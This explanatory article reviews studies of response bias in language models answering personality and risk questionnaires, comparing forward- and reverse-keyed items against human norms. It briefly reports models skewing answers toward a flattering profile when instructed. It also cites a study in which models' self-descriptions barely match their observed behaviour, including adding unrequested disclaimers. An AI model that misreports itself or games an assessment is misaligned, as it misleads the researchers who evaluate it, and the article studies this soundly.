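| 4 to everything | 4 | 2 | +1 |
| 2 to everything | 2 | 4 | −1 |
| 3 to everything | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 to forward-keyed items, 1 to reverse-keyed items | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Only the last row looks like a respondent choosing answers to fit a profile. A model that always answers 3 also has no gap, so a small gap is informative only if the trait score is far from the midpoint.

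### People and models on the same inventory

The main test used IPIP's 300-item substitute for the NEO PI-R, in which 40% to 60% of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed. Meyer and colleagues compared the models' answers with answers Johnson had collected from 20,993 people. They gave each model every item in a new conversation, with the wording that people see and an instruction to act as a respondent, and set the temperature to 0.

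They then checked whether respondents with high averages on the forward-keyed items had low averages on the reverse-keyed ones. This negative correlation is expected if respondents differ mainly in their traits. A positive correlation means that respondents differ mainly in how much they lean toward one end of the scale.

| Trait | People | All 56 models | Without five models that gave one answer throughout |
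|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | +0.73 | +0.63 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | +0.64 | +0.57 |
| Extraversion | −0.75 | +0.81 | +0.74 |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | +0.61 | +0.55 |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | +0.68 | +0.59 |

Bias accounts for a share of the differences between respondents equal to (1 + r) ÷ 2, where r is the correlation. That share is 9% to 16% for people and 81% to 90% for models.

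These percentages describe differences between models, so they don't show how inconsistent any one model is. If three models all steered toward an Agreeableness score of 4.5, with biases of −0.1, 0 and +0.1, their forward averages would be 4.4, 4.5 and 4.6, and their reverse averages 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6. The forward and reverse averages would correlate at +1, and bias would account for 100% of the differences between models, even though each model answered almost exactly as the key requires.

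The real models' trait scores cluster near the midpoint of the scale on all five traits, whereas models whose answers were aimed at a flattering profile would score high on Agreeableness and low on Neuroticism. GPT-4's averages were also close to the midpoint in 2024 when it received one item at a time.

Meyer and colleagues found a similar pattern when they added 24 measures of attitudes to risk, including questionnaires and choices between gambles. The more reverse-keyed items a measure had, the less consistent the models' answers to it were. Across the 29 measures, the correlation was −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people. Models seemed very consistent on measures with few or no reverse-keyed items, where always leaning the same way produces consistent scores. Their consistency fell to about zero on balanced measures.

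The pattern held in all ten versions of the procedure, including some that kept earlier items visible. Those versions matter because a model might use a key only after seeing enough items to recognize the test. But only the open-weight models were tested on them, so the study doesn't show whether the most capable models would answer differently if they could see a whole inventory.

### How large the gaps are

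For individual models, the researchers compared the two halves on 14 measures that had enough items of both kinds: the five personality traits, seven scales of impulsivity and sensation seeking, and two gambling tasks. They converted all the scores to a range of 0 to 1.

| Respondents | Average gap |
|---|---|
| The average person | 0.09 |
| 10 proprietary models | 0.23 |
| 46 open-weight models | 0.48 |
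| All models, personality traits only | 0.30 |
| All models, risk measures only | 0.51 |

The article labels these numbers as average response bias, but they are most likely the full gaps. A bias is half a gap, so it could not exceed 0.5 on this scale, yet the individual models range from 0.15 to 0.99. If the numbers are gaps, the open-weight models' average is close to the 0.5 gap produced by answering 4 to every item on a five-point scale. The personality average of 0.30 corresponds to 1.2 points on the original scale.

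The researchers averaged everyone's answers before comparing the halves, which makes people look less biased because tendencies to agree and disagree cancel out. Compared with individual people on the personality inventory, the proprietary models do quite well. Their typical bias matched the human median on Agreeableness and Conscientiousness, was about twice the median on Openness and Extraversion, and fell in between on Neuroticism. Meyer and colleagues consider the averaged answers a fairer standard, since an individual's answers contain random noise that inflates the bias estimate, while models at temperature 0 have no sampling noise. Both comparisons are reasonable, but the best models look less biased when compared with individuals than with the average.

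Among the open-weight models, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, larger ones had slightly less bias, but the correlation was weak (between −0.14 and −0.25) and not statistically significant for any trait. The ten proprietary models had less bias than the open-weight ones, significantly so on Agreeableness and Neuroticism. They included three Claude models and three versions of GPT-5.4, all tested in April and May 2026. The researchers still describe the gaps for Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 as substantial.

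*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) had earlier reported the same gap, calculated by subtracting the score on the reverse-keyed half of IPIP's 50-item questionnaire from the score on the forward-keyed half. The gap was 0.6 points for GPT-4 and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, while the average for about a million people was close to zero. GPT-4's gap was larger than that of 89% of those people.

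All three of those models leaned toward agreeing, as acquiescence would predict. Of the 56 newer models, some leaned toward agreeing and others toward disagreeing. Training that made models try to please users would not obviously produce both tendencies.

### Negated items and items about human life

Many reverse-keyed items contain a negation, which language models often handle badly. A model that overlooked the "don't" in "Don't talk a lot" would rate the item as if it were forward-keyed, and the mistake would look the same as response bias. Negation can also make an answer hard to interpret. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids negative yes/no questions because "yes" doesn't always mean agreement.

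Meyer and colleagues repeated the analysis without the negated reverse-keyed items, leaving items such as "I keep my cool", which counts against Neuroticism. If negation had caused the positive correlations, they should have dropped sharply, but they changed by between −0.03 and +0.08. Models also answered inconsistently on an impulsivity questionnaire in which only one of the 30 items contains an explicit negation. Misread negations therefore can't explain the overall result, although the check covers the models as a group, and some individual models might still have smaller gaps without negated items.

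A model could also disagree with both halves of a pair for a sensible reason. Neither "I like to go to parties" nor "I prefer to stay at home" describes a computer program. A model that rates both as very inaccurate has responded to the content of each item, but the formula gives it a bias of −2, the largest possible. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that many items apply only to something with a body or a will, and that questionnaires written for people may not be valid for models.

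Some evidence suggests that models differ in how they treat reverse-keyed items. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires and found that a single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the differences in their scores. This dimension was partly related to how readily a model endorses statements about feelings and bodily sensations, and partly to how socially desirable the statements are. Six properties of the items, including these two, explained only 22.1% of the variation in how closely items were related to the dimension.

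Models' denial of human experiences can't explain why some models lean toward agreeing, nor can it explain the results on gambling tasks, which don't require a body. Plisiecki and colleagues also asked models to answer as a typical human. Comparing forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items again under that instruction would show how much of the gap between them comes from items that don't fit a machine.

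### Knowing a key and using it

A model can know a key, in the sense that it can describe how answers are scored, without using that knowledge to choose its answers. The large gaps are evidence against models generally answering personality questionnaires from a memorized key, since a model that did so consistently would have little or no gap. They are much weaker evidence about whether models know the key.

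At least one model, Llama 3.1 70B, was in both Meyer and colleagues' panel and the Seoul study. In the Seoul study, it named the right trait for nearly all the BFI-44 items. But it scored the response options only slightly better than chance, and hit target scores only slightly better than a model that never reverses an item would.

Llama is therefore a poor example of a model that knows a key without using it. It belongs to the open-weight group, whose gaps averaged 0.48. It struggled to apply the key even when the prompt mentioned reverse-coding, so a large gap is unsurprising. Qwen3 14B and 32B, which also fit the panel's selection rules, would be better examples because both applied the BFI-44's key almost perfectly in Seoul.

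Results from the proprietary models hint that a model may know an inventory's key without using it when answering about itself. GPT-5 applied the BFI-44's key without error, yet its successor GPT-5.4 still had a noticeable gap when it answered about itself. However, these results come from different models and different inventories, and knowing the BFI-44's key doesn't imply knowing the key to a 300-item IPIP form.

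Models can coordinate their answers across forward- and reverse-keyed items when given a goal. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, nine proprietary models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, played 50 invented people and rated 60 IPIP statements, some of them reverse-keyed. When told to make a good impression, all nine raised their scores on four of the Big Five traits and lowered their Neuroticism scores. Agreeing more with every statement could not have produced this pattern, because agreeing with statements about worry raises Neuroticism scores.

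This doesn't require a memorized key, but it suggests that a capable model's gap could come from having no particular profile to aim for, rather than from being unable to tell whether agreeing with an item indicates more or less of a trait. This explanation can't be extended to the smaller open-weight models, because some of them may be unable to tell.

### What a small gap can mean

People usually answer forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items consistently without knowing the key, because their answers reflect how they see themselves. A model with a distinctive trait score and only a small gap between its scores on the two kinds of items might be doing something similar.

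A language model could have a stable trait. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open-weight models rate over 100,000 words on qualities such as arousal and morality. After they separated out each model's general lean toward high or low ratings, an average of 16.9% of the variation still came from how particular models rated particular words. The study shows that models can differ in stable ways even when response bias is present, though rating words isn't the same as having a personality.

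A model could also have learned a consistent way of describing itself that doesn't match its behavior. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 240 rating items about things chatbots do, such as adding disclaimers nobody asked for. About half were reverse-keyed, and because the items were new, no model could have memorized their key. The answers formed five highly consistent scales, but the models' scores correlated on average only 0.09 with people's ratings of their behavior. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as much less guarded than most models, while human raters found it slightly more guarded than average.

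Some of that consistency may come from response bias, if most of the items on a scale are keyed in the same direction. Contreras has released the answers, so researchers could check this by scoring the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items separately.

The remaining possibility is that models use the key when they answer. This would fit the smaller gaps between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed answers on personality than on risk, and Meyer and colleagues suggest that models have probably read more about personality tests and how people answer them. But the response formats also differ. A choice between two gambles has no middle option, so at temperature 0 even a slight preference for option B can make a model choose B every time, which produces the largest possible gap. In one of the gambling tasks, the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed problems also differ in whether they involve gains or losses,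 so a model that treats gains and losses differently would appear biased.

To separate knowing the key from using it, researchers could give a model the same inventory three times, asking it first to score the response options, then to answer about itself, and then to aim for the highest possible Extraversion score. Suppose the model scored the options correctly and showed no gap between forward- and reverse-keyed items when aiming high, but showed a large gap when describing itself. That model could clearly apply the key but would not be using it in its own answers. If the gap was small all three times, researchers would still need items whose published scoring contradicts their plain meaning to tell whether the model was using the key or just reading the items.
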